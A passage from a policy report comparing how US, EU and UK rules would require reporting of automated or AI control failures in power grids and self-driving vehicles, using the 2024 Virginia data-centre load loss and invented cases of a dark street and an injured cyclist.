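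CISA had not published its final incident reporting rule under CIRCIA by November 10, 2026, when *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still awaiting White House review. The law's deadlines pointed to October 2025, according to *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). CISA delayed the rule until May 2026, then missed that date too. It had planned public meetings for March and April 2026, but a lapse in Homeland Security's funding forced it to postpone them until June. Its next target was September, and it sent the rule for review on October 1, according to *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (Paubox, 2026).

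Industry opposition also slowed the rule. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, lists companies' main objections: the proposal covered too many of them, overlapped with other cybersecurity rules, demanded sensitive information and would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents. The complaint about overlap is well founded. A cyber incident at a utility can already require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026).

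A malfunction without an attacker would almost certainly not count as an incident under CIRCIA. The law uses an existing federal definition of an incident as something that jeopardizes computer systems or their information "without lawful authority", and a utility's own controller has authority to switch circuits, even when it switches the wrong one. CISA has expanded its incident form while the rule is pending, but the new fields that Mascellino describes concern hackers' techniques.

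### The Virginia data centers

In July 2024, automatic equipment in Virginia disconnected about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid in under two minutes. Except for one broken part, the equipment worked as its owners had designed it to, and no attack was involved.

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, a lightning arrester, which protects a power line from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the line's protection cleared the fault in 42 milliseconds. Automatic controls at each end of the line then tried three times to switch it back on, which is often worthwhile because many faults are brief, as when a branch touches a wire and falls away. The broken arrester was still there, so every attempt caused another short circuit and another dip in voltage, to between 25% and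 40% of normal.

| Voltage dip | Seconds after the first | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Arrester failed |
| 2 | 0.5 | Both ends switched back on |
| 3 | 15.9 | First end tried again |
| 4 | 21.3 | Second end tried again |
| 5 | 76.2 | First end's last attempt |
| 6 | 81.7 | Second end's last attempt |

Data centers have backup systems that take over as soon as the voltage drops. A site that uses batteries normally returns to the grid soon after the voltage recovers, but one that uses a flywheel and a diesel engine normally stays off the grid until someone reconnects it by hand. Some data centers also had a control that counted voltage dips and, after a set number within a set time, typically three in a minute, moved the site to backup power until staff reconnected it.

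At the third dip, less than 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid and stayed off for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the line's repeated attempts to reconnect and the data centers' controls, which count dips. The utility's equipment did not disconnect any of the data centers.

Automated protection, not AI, disconnected those buildings from the grid. A control counted to three and then followed a setting that someone had chosen in advance. Some of the computers in the buildings may have been running AI models, but those models did not control the disconnection.

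Accounts differ on how dangerous the event was. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports that 60 data centers dropped off the grid at once, and that the grid operator PJM and the local utility Dominion had to reduce power generation quickly to avoid widespread blackouts. NERC found that the grid's frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 hertz and settled within about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7% above its nominal level and operators had to lower it, but NERC did not consider either change a threat to reliability. These measurements suggest that the grid was not as close to a blackout as the headline implies. NERC was concerned that, as data centers grow, a larger disconnection might push frequency or voltage too far.

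### How NERC investigated

NERC could reconstruct the dips from grid measurements, but those measurements didn't show why so much demand stayed off. It learned about the data centers' counting controls from the owners. Data centers were not registered with NERC as companies subject to its standards, and one of the questions in its review was whether they should be.

NERC published the review on January 8, 2025, six months after the event. It gives the time of each dip to the millisecond and explains how the different backup systems behave, far more detail than DOE-417's public tables contain. It doesn't name the state, the utility or any data center. Reuters (2025) traced the fault to a Dominion line near Fairfax by examining thousands of pages of regulatory documents and interviewing about a dozen industry executives.

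It is unclear whether the loss had to be reported. The part that lasted for hours was four times DOE-417's 300 MW threshold. But that threshold applies to an "uncontrolled loss", and a company could argue that customers' equipment had switched them to backup power by design. Under EOP-004, a loss is reportable only if it results from a grid emergency, and this one arguably did not. NERC's review does not mention a report under either set of rules.

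A larger loss followed two years later, on July 22, 2026, when data centers in Northern Virginia disconnected 3.8 gigawatts of demand from the grid, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that this was the same failure mode, because a line fault had again triggered protective systems at data centers across the region at the same time. NERC had publicly explained the problem 18 months earlier, but data center owners had no general duty to change their settings.

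That is likely to change. Six days before the second event, FERC ordered NERC to file reliability standards for large computing sites by December 31, 2026. NERC's draft criteria would require sites with at least 20 MW of connected load to register if they meet certain other conditions. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q1 2026 Update* (2026) says the new standards will set measurable requirements for registered companies.

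### The dark street on each form

In the invented dark-street case, a controller wrongly disconnects forty houses and a resident falls. If each house is using two kilowatts, the loss is 0.08 MW. The company would not have to report the incident under any of the federal rules, although a state might have its own rules.

If the same error disconnects 60,000 homes for two hours, a loss of 120 MW, the outage exceeds DOE-417's threshold of 50,000 customers, and the company has six hours to report it. If a hacker instead takes over the controller and disconnects only the original forty houses, the company must report it within one hour, because DOE-417 has no minimum size for a cyber event that interrupts operations.

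| Report | Software error, 40 houses | Software error, 60,000 homes | Hacker, 40 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE-417 | No | Yes, within six hours | Yes, within one hour |
| EOP-004 | No | Probably not | No |
| CIP-008 | No | No | Only if the hacker targeted computers that the standard covers |
| CIRCIA, once in force | No | No | Only if the final rule covers the company and the incident |

EOP-004 probably doesn't apply to the larger error, because 120 MW is below its thresholds for an uncontrolled loss. That amount is above the 100 MW threshold for emergency disconnections, but there was no real emergency, since the controller was responding to a bad reading.

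The company reporting the 60,000-home outage must then choose a cause. The Department of Energy's *Form DOE-417 Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report* has boxes for weather, theft, equipment failures and several kinds of attack, including one for suspicious drones, but none for software, automation or AI. The company could tick "Operator action(s)", which would suggest that control-room staff made the mistake. It could also tick "Other" or, if its engineers were still investigating, "Unknown".

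The comments beside the boxes are public, and the company could explain the controller's role there, but it doesn't have to. It must give the cause "as appropriate" in the Schedule 2 narrative, but "incorrect automatic switching" would be accurate without showing whether the controller was a machine-learning model or a timer. Even a full explanation in the narrative might never become public.

Neither DOE-417 nor NERC's form has a field for injuries. However large the outage, the resident's fall would appear only if the company knew about it and chose to mention it.

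### Whether the forms could reveal an AI failure

Automated driving has disrupted transport in documented cases, such as when Waymo vehicles stopped during the San Francisco blackout, but the federal infrastructure forms would not have recorded these disruptions.

The public tables of electricity incidents cannot show whether AI control has caused an outage. Entries since 2000 cover only large events, sorted by broad cause. An outage caused by an AI controller might be recorded the same way as one caused by a faulty switch. The tables would omit an AI error that affected only a few streets or that an engineer corrected in time. The absence of AI failures from these tables is therefore very weak evidence that AI controllers are reliable.

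The criterion for loss of control would not fill this gap, because it applies when a staffed control center completely loses its ability to monitor or control the grid for 30 minutes. It does not cover a controller that makes poor decisions while staff can still see the screens and override it.

Adding a box to DOE-417 would be simple. The department already has a separate criterion for inverter-based resources, such as solar farms and batteries, which requires companies to report a loss of 500 MW for more than 30 minutes. Wording the box would be harder. Automatic switches operate in many ordinary faults, so a box marked "automation" would soon be ticked too often to be useful. If the box were marked "AI", people would argue about what counts, and it would not have covered the Virginia event.

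Regulators would learn more by asking whether software chose the action without human approval and, if so, whether it followed a fixed rule or a trained model. Companies might not know within an hour, but they could answer in the final report. The answers would identify AI's role only in events that companies must already report. To learn about smaller errors, regulators would need a lower reporting threshold for wrong automated decisions or a voluntary system for reporting near misses, like the one in aviation.

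### Secrecy and its cost

The case for keeping parts of these reports secret is strong. A complete DOE-417 narrative names the substations, power lines and generators that failed, shows where the grid split, and describes the damage. An attacker could use it to choose targets. A report of a cyberattack also describes how the intruder got in, possibly before other companies have fixed the same weakness. Companies may also give fuller accounts if they know the public won't see them.

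The law exempts much of this information from disclosure as Critical Electric Infrastructure Information, and companies can also claim exemptions for trade secrets. The department can share the reports with other federal agencies and must produce them if a court orders it to. NERC is a private body, so outsiders cannot simply use the federal public-records law to request its files.

But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check the official account. Researchers can't count software failures, and a city can't find out whether the fault that caused its outage has occurred elsewhere. In *Electric Disturbance Events*, the campaigner Mabee (2019) complained that the department's public data were incomplete and confusing compared with NERC's reports.

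Secrecy can also prevent companies from learning from one another. Savalia wants utilities to publish how their lines reconnect after a fault, because data centers can't adjust their controls to a sequence they haven't seen. To inform them, a utility may not need to publish the sequence, since it could send it directly to the data centers on that line.

Withholding the location of a large disturbance may protect very little. Reuters identified the 2024 line about two months after NERC published its anonymous review. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that, on the day of the 2026 event, a company with 1.4 million electrical sensors traced the center of the disturbance to Northern Virginia. A capable attacker could buy or collect similar data, while an ordinary resident would have to wait for a journalist to report the location.

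NERC's review of the Virginia event is a reasonable compromise for technical learning. It removed the names but kept the sequence of events, so engineers elsewhere could look for the same problem. Security is a much weaker reason to withhold a bare statement that software made the wrong decision. If naming the company would draw attackers to its controller, the Energy Department could publish only a yearly total of such incidents.

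## The EU AI Act on infrastructure

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of certain AI systems to report serious incidents, whether or not an attacker was involved, and one badly injured person can be enough. American electricity companies, by contrast, report attacks and large losses of supply, so they would not tell any federal agency about a software error that cut power to forty houses. For infrastructure, the Act may require almost no reporting where other EU reporting laws apply, and in practice the duty will cover almost no one before December 2027.

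The Act calls the company that develops an AI system, or sells it under its own name, the *provider*. The company that uses the system is the *deployer*. On an electricity network, the provider is usually an outside supplier and the deployer is the network operator. A network operator that builds its own controller is both.

### Which systems count as high-risk

The reporting duty covers only high-risk AI systems. Under point 2 of the Act's Annex III, these include AI intended as a safety component in managing or operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The European Commission says these systems are included because their failure could endanger lives and noticeably disrupt social and economic activity.

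The system must first count as AI. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* repeats the definition of an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs. This definition covers both machine learning and expert systems that reason from encoded knowledge. The control in the Virginia data centers that counted three voltage dips and switched to backup power would almost certainly not qualify.

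The system must also be a safety component. Recital 55, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. One example it gives is a system that monitors water pressure. By this description, software that disconnects an overheating cable is a safety component, while software that routes power in normal operation may not be, although an error in either could cut power to the same street.

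The EU narrowed the definition in July 2026. According to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, but not if it is intended solely for automation, service efficiency or better performance. Since the provider determines the intended purpose, a supplier that markets its controller as a tool for efficient load balancing can more easily argue that the controller is not high-risk. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* interprets the change more cautiously, as excluding such systems only if their failure would create no health or safety risk. Many grid controllers would not be excluded under that condition, because their failure would create such a risk.

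In the invented dark-street case, the controller is probably high-risk if its job is to disconnect customers before a cable overheats and starts a fire. If its job were to shift load to save energy, the supplier would have a fair argument that the reporting duty never applied.

### What makes a disruption serious and irreversible

Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

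- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure"
- a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act does not explain what makes a disruption serious or irreversible. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes that a disruption is serious if, for example, it threatens lives, destroys key infrastructure or disrupts social and economic activity. Most large power cuts would meet this test, so whether a disruption is both serious and irreversible depends almost entirely on whether it is irreversible. The draft's examples of irreversible disruption include damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, the loss of specialized equipment that is not readily available, contaminated water or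 soil, and a substation that would take years to replace.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider has to report an incident as an infrastructure disruption only if the disruption is both serious and irreversible. Most blackouts are reversible because engineers can switch the power back on. If an AI controller cut off a third of a city for two days but destroyed nothing, the provider would not have to report it as an infrastructure disruption. The provider would have to report it if the controller wrecked a large transformer that nobody could replace for two years.

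A high reporting threshold spares the authorities many reports about outages that other laws already cover. But it fits badly with the draft's first stated aim, an early-warning system for harmful patterns. The Act would not require reports of smaller outages that might reveal a fault before it destroys a substation, unless those outages hurt someone or did serious damage. The Commission wants to follow the definitions of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, but the Act has no equivalent of the OECD's lower tier for AI incidents that disrupt critical infrastructure to any degree.

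A power cut to forty houses falls far short of irreversible disruption, but the resident's fall might qualify as harm to health. Under the draft, such harm includes temporary impairment of a body function and conditions that require inpatient hospital treatment. A broken wrist would probably count as temporary impairment.

### From the fall to the report

Under the European Commission's draft, an AI system can cause harm indirectly. It counts as the cause if the harm would not have happened, or probably would not have happened, without the incident or malfunction. The draft's examples of indirect harm include a doctor who misses an illness because software misread a scan, and a lender that refuses a loan because of a faulty credit score. In each example, a person or organization acts on the AI's output before the harm follows. None of the examples involves a power cut, but the test fits a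 resident's fall during one, because the resident would probably not have fallen with the lights on.

The draft excludes harm caused by unexpected errors by the system's users. The supplier could therefore dispute the causal link if an engineer at the network company had entered the wrong settings. If a broken sensor gave a false reading and the software responded correctly to it, the supplier could also argue that the AI did not malfunction.

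The deadlines are in Article 73, which the European Commission's *Article 73* page reproduces as amended.

| Serious incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Irreversible infrastructure disruption | 2 days after awareness |
| Widespread infringement, a breach that harms people in several member states | 2 days after awareness |
| Death | 10 days after awareness |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days after awareness |

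These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the AI system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have done so. If someone died, it must report as soon as it suspects such a link. The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. The provider can file an incomplete report first, and the draft recommends doing so if nobody yet knows whether a disruption is irreversible.

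Suppose all these rules are in force and the resident's claim letter reaches the network company on January 20, 2029. The company must inform the supplier immediately, which under the draft means within 24 hours. If it does so on January 21, the supplier has until February 5 to report the fall, as days are counted in the draft. If the supplier does not answer within 24 hours, the network company takes over its duties and must report the fall itself. If the resident never writes, the two companies might never learn of an injury to report.

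After reporting, the supplier must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could hide the cause. The draft treats software updates and changes to log files as possible alterations of this kind. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the resident that a report exists.

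The Act required the Commission to issue its guidance by August 2, 2025. The Commission published a draft on September 26, 2025, and took comments until November 7, according to its *AI Act* (2025) consultation page. It promised guidance during 2026 in a statement reposted in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the document as a draft after the July amendment in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, and there was no sign of a final version by early December. The draft is unfinished, with dots in place of some examples.

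### How other reporting laws narrow the duty

Article 73(9) may remove the duty to report the fall. It applies to Annex III systems whose providers are subject to other EU laws with "equivalent" reporting obligations. Under the AI Act, those providers have to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations.

Two EU directives could narrow the reporting duty for AI systems in critical infrastructure. NIS2 covers the security of network and information systems, and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) covers the ability of essential services to withstand disruption of any kind. The European Commission reasons in its draft that, because both directives apply to the infrastructure sectors in Annex III, point 2, incidents involving AI systems in those sectors need to be reported under the AI Act only if they concern fundamental rights.

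This reading is doubtful. Article 73(9) depends on whether the *provider* is subject to an equivalent duty, but the directives mainly bind the companies that run essential services. A supplier of grid software may fall outside both directives, or fall under NIS2 only for incidents affecting its own services. The draft also contradicts itself. An earlier passage says that a disruption reported under NIS2 must also count as a serious incident under the AI Act, provided it is irreversible. That passage and the two-day deadline for infrastructure would have little purpose if infrastructure systems were exempt from everything except fundamental-rights reports.

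The narrow reading has a practical advantage, since a network company and its supplier would not both have to report the same outage under different laws. But the directives cover only disruptions to the service, while the AI Act also covers injuries to people.

NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises data, or services that network and information systems provide, including their availability. The definition does not require an attacker, so a controller's own error can count, which it cannot under the American cyber rules. A company must report an incident if it is significant, for example because it caused or could have caused severe operational disruption or considerable material or non-material damage to other people. Such damage might conceivably include a bad injury. The company must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final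 report within a month of that notification. The final report must identify the likely root cause, so the regulator would have a better chance of learning about a software fault than it does from the American forms. Where appropriate, the company must also tell its customers about significant incidents likely to affect their service.

CER requires critical entities to notify an authority within 24 hours of incidents that significantly disrupt an essential service or could do so. They must therefore report some near misses, even without an attack. Significance depends partly on the number of users affected, the duration and the area. Each member state designates its own critical entities. Both laws are directives, so each country also writes its own detailed rules.

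The table shows how these laws apply to the dark street and to some larger failures, assuming that the AI Act's duties are in force and that neither directive covers the controller's supplier.

| Event | AI Act, as the draft reads Article 73(9) | AI Act, by the wording of Article 73(9) | NIS2 or CER report by the network company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 houses lose power and a resident breaks a wrist | No | Yes, within 15 days | Probably not |
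| 60,000 homes lose power for two hours, with no harm | No | No | Probably, within 24 hours |
| A transformer is destroyed and takes two years to replace | No | Yes, within two days | Yes, within 24 hours |
| The controller systematically cuts off poor districts | Yes, within 15 days | Yes, within 15 days | Only if the disruption is significant |

The last row adapts the draft's example of load-shedding software that uses a proxy for household income to decide whose power to cut. The draft requires large-scale interference with rights, so wrongly cutting power to one street would not be enough.

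The Commission has also proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws, including CER. A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) expects limited benefit, because companies would still have to file some reports on the same incident elsewhere. The related amendments to NIS2 were still being negotiated when the AI Act's amendment took effect in July.

### Complaints and explanations

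Article 85 gives individuals the right to complain to the market surveillance authority, and Steptoe notes that organizations have this right too. A resident does not have to be a customer of the network company or prove an injury.

The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures, but the article does not require it to decide the resident's case or order a remedy. A person who complains under EU data protection law has stronger rights. The data protection authority must tell them the outcome, and they can go to court if it fails to deal with the complaint or goes three months without updating them.

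According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right to an explanation excludes "systems listed under point 2" of Annex III, the point that covers infrastructure, so the resident cannot rely on it.

The drafting history does not clearly show why the right to an explanation has an exception for infrastructure, and neither the article nor the recital that introduces it gives a reason. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no such right. The European Parliament added one in 2023 without the exception, which appeared in the text that Parliament then negotiated with the member states' governments. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organizations, takes credit for calling for the right in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) and argues that consumers must "always" receive explanations of AI-driven decisions that affect them individually.

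In the Commission's own example, load-shedding software discriminates against poor districts. People there would be affected by exactly the kind of decision that Article 86 is meant to explain, but they couldn't ask for an explanation under it. Lawmakers may have exempted infrastructure AI because they thought it acts on pipes and cables and does not make decisions about people, which is hard to reconcile with this example. They made the same exception in Article 27, which requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. They may also have worried that explanations would expose weaknesses to attackers, but, as with the American outage reports, that is little reason to withhold a brief statement of what the software got wrong.

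The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, fills only part of this gap. Its Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where a contract or the person's consent allows such a decision, the person can demand human intervention and contest the outcome. This is closer to an appeal than anything the AI Act offers. The GDPR also gives people access to meaningful information about the logic of these decisions. The research program AlgoSoc has published an argument that this older right overshadows the AI Act's Article 86.

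The GDPR applies only to personal data. The controller that cut power to the street acted on a sensor reading from a cable, which is not about any particular resident, so Article 22 almost certainly does not apply. Article 22 would be more useful to a household whose smart meter automatically cut off the supply over an unpaid bill. The resident would also have an arguable case if the controller had used each home's meter readings to choose which homes to disconnect.

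### What applies now

The AI Act's general start date was August 2, 2026. The July amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems and set most of the duties for them. These sections now apply from December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 73, 85 and 86 are in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone.

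Published accounts disagree about when the incident-reporting duty starts. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026, though the page may predate the amendment. White & Case also describes the deferral as limited to Chapter III. But Latvijas Banka gives December 2, 2027 for the incident-reporting duty, and the European Commission gives the same date for the "obligations regarding high-risk systems listed in Annex III".

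The later date is the right one in practice. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, but Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. So is Article 26(5), which requires deployers to tell providers about incidents. One could argue that Annex III already lists the high-risk uses and that this is enough for Article 73 to apply.

Article 111(2), as amended by the European Parliament and Council, exempts providers and deployers of high-risk systems from "this Regulation" as a whole if the systems were put on the market or into service before Chapter III's start date. The exemption ends if a system's design changes significantly on or after that date. Every infrastructure system in use in December 2026 predates the start date and is therefore covered. If one of them disconnects a street and someone falls as a result, its supplier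 does not have to report the fall under the AI Act, however Article 73(9) is read.

The exemption could last for many years because it depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market. A supplier that sells one controller in November 2027 can keep selling the same design in 2035 without new obligations. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* also highlights this date. That deadline might cover a controller for a city-run water service but not one for a private electricity company. Frequent software updates could end the exemption sooner if any of them changes the design significantly.

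The right to complain under Article 85 has applied since August 2026, but a resident whose street was wrongly disconnected would struggle to identify a breach. The Act's prohibitions on certain uses of AI and most of its transparency rules already apply, but they have little to do with such a disconnection. NIS2 and CER do not depend on the AI Act's dates, so a network company already has to report significant disruptions wherever its country has put those directives into national law.

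### Why most of the Act does not reach road vehicles

"Road traffic" in Annex III refers to managing traffic, for example with AI that controls signals. Cars are instead covered by the motor vehicle law listed in Section B of Annex I, and Article 2(2) exempts AI in products covered by Section B laws from nearly all of the Act's direct requirements. The European Commission's draft confirms that Article 73 does not apply to this AI. The Commission's FAQ can be confusing because it gives autonomous vehicles as an example of high-risk AI. A driverless car may be high-risk under the Act and still be subject to duties under vehicle law.

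The EU plans to write requirements equivalent to Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act into those product laws. Those articles cover areas including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, but not incident reporting, complaints or explanations. The July amendment moved industrial machinery into Section B as well, but required the Commission to bring the substance of Article 73 into machinery law by August 2028. It contains no similar requirement for cars.

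Vehicle law has its own reporting system. Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions for approving automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles and robotaxis that operate within a set area. It does not cover Level 2 driver assistance. The manufacturer must notify the Commission and the authorities that approve and police vehicles, without delay, of any critical occurrence, which is a collision with the automation engaged in which someone needs medical attention, an air bag deploys or the damage exceeds a threshold. The manufacturer has a month to report certain other safety problems that it needs to fix, and must report each year on the system's performance.

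The yearly report is broader than NHTSA's crash-reporting order. It can include faults, emergency maneuvers that prevented a collision, failures to reach a safe stop, and problems involving a remote operator. NHTSA declined to collect near misses in 2026, partly because of the reporting burden. The European rule currently covers far fewer vehicles, so it is a weak test of whether the approach would work for a fleet the size of Waymo's.

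The manufacturer must make the report, but it may not be the company that operates the robotaxi, and it may know less than the operator about what happened. The regulation gives an injured cyclist no right to add to the report or contest it. If a stopped shuttle delayed an ambulance without a collision, the event might appear only in the yearly report, months after the city's dispatchers had dealt with it.

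## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

In Britain, if a robotaxi knocked down a cyclist, the car's insurer would pay compensation, a regulator would decide whether to penalize the company, and government inspectors could look for the cause without blaming anyone. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* requires the insurer to pay, and the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the regulator and inspectors their powers. Most of the 2024 Act had not come into force by mid-2026, so nobody has yet tested the whole system.

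### Compensation from the insurer

Under the 2018 Act, the insurer must pay if an insured automated vehicle causes or partly causes an accident while driving itself on a road or in another public place, and someone suffers damage. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. A vehicle is driving itself only if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it, so the rule does not cover Level 2 driver assistance.

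Damage means death, injury or harm to property. It excludes harm to the car itself, goods it carries for payment, and property in the insured person's custody. The Act caps claims for property damage but not for injury. If the car belongs to a public body that is exempt from compulsory insurance, the owner pays.

The Act does not define "caused", so insurers are likely to dispute whether a vehicle caused an accident. If a robotaxi brakes for a plastic bag and a cyclist behind it swerves into a parked van, the insurer could argue that the cyclist was following too closely. A patient whose ambulance is stuck behind a stationary robotaxi would find it harder to claim, because a delay may not count as an accident.

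If the injured person was partly at fault, the insurer pays less, as in an ordinary injury claim. Courts normally set the reduction by comparing the two sides' fault, but a car cannot be negligent, so the Act requires courts to treat the car's behavior as if it were the insurer's fault. The person in charge of the car gets nothing if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting it start driving itself at the wrong time.

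A policy can also exclude injuries to insured people who altered the software against the policy's terms, or who failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The insurer must still pay an injured cyclist, but can then recover the money from the insured person responsible if the policy allows.

Once a judgment, arbitration award or binding settlement fixes the amount, anyone else liable to the cyclist for the accident becomes liable to the insurer. This could be the carmaker, a software developer or another driver. The insurer may then have to prove negligence or a defect, but the cyclist's compensation no longer depends on the result.

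This arrangement helps most when the company holds nearly all the evidence, as Cruise did. An insurer can afford engineers and may handle enough claims to notice a pattern. But if the company at fault is the insurer's own customer, the insurer may have nobody else to pursue and may simply raise the premium.

### What companies must tell the government

The 2024 Act puts duties on two kinds of company. The *authorized self-driving entity*, which could be the carmaker or the software developer, must ensure that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. The *licensed operator* must detect and respond to problems on trips when no one in the car is responsible for taking over. One company can hold both roles.

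The Act lets the transport secretary make regulations requiring both kinds of company to collect information and share it with public authorities or private businesses. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a Department for Transport call for evidence, gives the example of sharing data with insurers so that they can resolve claims. The Act itself does not list reportable incidents. Such a list would have to come from regulations, as would thresholds and deadlines like those that make up much of NHTSA's crash-reporting order.

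The transport secretary can also demand specific documents or require a company to produce a worker for questioning, even if the worker is based abroad. This could be useful if a remote assistant in another country gave a car the wrong answer.

A company commits an offense if it gives the government information that is misleading about safety or fails to provide required safety information. Unlike in the American case against Cruise, prosecutors do not have to prove intent. The company can defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Anyone who destroys or alters such information to keep the truth from the government also commits an offense.

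The maximum sentence for these offenses is five years in prison. It rises to 14 years if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. For example, the longer sentence could apply if a company hid three near misses with cyclists at the same kind of turn, and one of its cars then killed a cyclist while making that kind of turn. A company can be fined but not imprisoned, so the Act also makes some individuals liable. Regulations can require a company to nominate someone responsible for its information, and that person is also guilty of the company's offense unless they prove they were diligent. Senior managers who consent to the offense are guilty too.

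Ministers can also require police forces, councils and Transport for London (TfL) to report incidents they learn of in their work. This would give the regulator a source other than the company. Fire and ambulance services are not on the list, although fire department records provided some of the best evidence about the San Francisco blackout.

The public may see little of this information. Anyone who discloses what a company was required to supply commits an offense unless the company consents or the law allows it. The Act requires a yearly public report on how automated vehicles perform, but does not require the government to publish individual incident reports. Outsiders would therefore have fewer reports to check than in the United States, although British companies could face harsher penalties than American ones for misleading reports.

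### Inspectors who do not assign blame

The 2024 Act requires the transport secretary to appoint at least one inspector of automated vehicle incidents. Inspectors may investigate any incident that arises from an authorized vehicle's presence on a road and harms, or could have harmed, people or property. This covers near misses and probably some cases where a stopped car blocks an ambulance. Ministers can exclude types of incident by regulation, and inspectors choose which of the others to investigate.

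Inspectors can require anyone to hand over information or leave evidence untouched. They can search premises and seize equipment with a warrant, or without one in urgent cases. They can also obtain evidence from the police and interview witnesses, including suspects, before the police do. Obstructing an inspector carries up to two years in prison.

The Act states that it is "no part" of the inspectors' purpose to establish blame or liability. A report can include findings from which readers could infer blame, but it cannot give an opinion on who is to blame. For example, an inspector could write that the software mistook a cyclist for a parked bicycle and that the company had seen the same error in testing, but not that the company was negligent.

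The Act leaves it to regulations whether courts can use inspectors' reports, whether inspectors publish them, and whether interested people can comment on drafts. The evidence behind a report is better protected, since disclosing it without legal authority or the consent of whoever supplied it is an offense.

An injured cyclist can claim from the insurer without proving why the software failed, so keeping the findings out of court to encourage engineers to speak openly should do the cyclist little harm. The insurer would still want the findings when it tried to recover what it had paid.

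The inspectors are civil servants who work on terms set by the transport secretary, who also authorizes the vehicles. An inspector might therefore have to conclude that the Department for Transport had approved an unsafe car. The department also promotes the industry, which it says could be worth up to £42 billion by 2035. Britain's air accident investigators belong to the same department, but a separate body, the Civil Aviation Authority, regulates airlines. The department describes the automated vehicle inspectors as independent, but nothing in the Act expressly prevents ministers from interfering in an investigation.

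### The robotaxi and the cyclist

Suppose that in June 2029, with both Acts fully in force, an authorized robotaxi in London turns across a cycle lane and breaks a cyclist's collarbone.

1. The cyclist claims from the car's insurer, using a witness's account to show that the car was driving itself and at least partly caused the crash. The claim is worth £15,000, but the cyclist had no lights and accepts 20% of the blame, so the insurer pays £12,000.
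2. The company reports the crash if the regulations require it. The police may have to report it too.
3. The regulator considers whether the car committed a *traffic infraction*, which includes anything that would have been an offense if a person had been driving. If so, it can fine the company, order it to prevent similar infractions, or restrict or suspend the car's authorization.
4. An inspector may investigate why the software made the turn. The inspector reports to the transport secretary, who does not have to send the cyclist a copy unless regulations require it.
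5. The insurer tries to recover the £12,000 from anyone else who was liable, such as a software supplier.

The regulator could also issue a *redress notice*, which requires the company to make up for loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance to road users. If the notice orders a payment to the cyclist, the cyclist can recover it as a debt. This power could help people the insurance rule does not cover, such as bus passengers stuck behind a stopped robotaxi. But nobody has a right to demand a redress notice, and the regulator can issue one only if the car committed an infraction or the company broke a regulatory requirement.

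The company can appeal to a tribunal against a notice, a fine or a suspension. This is a stronger right than a hearing before California's DMV, which reviews its own decision. The cyclist has no right to appeal if the regulator does nothing.

### How far the air accident model fits

Air accident investigators can spend months on one crash because airliners rarely crash. They use flight recorders designed to survive an impact, and their findings often apply to every aircraft of the same type.

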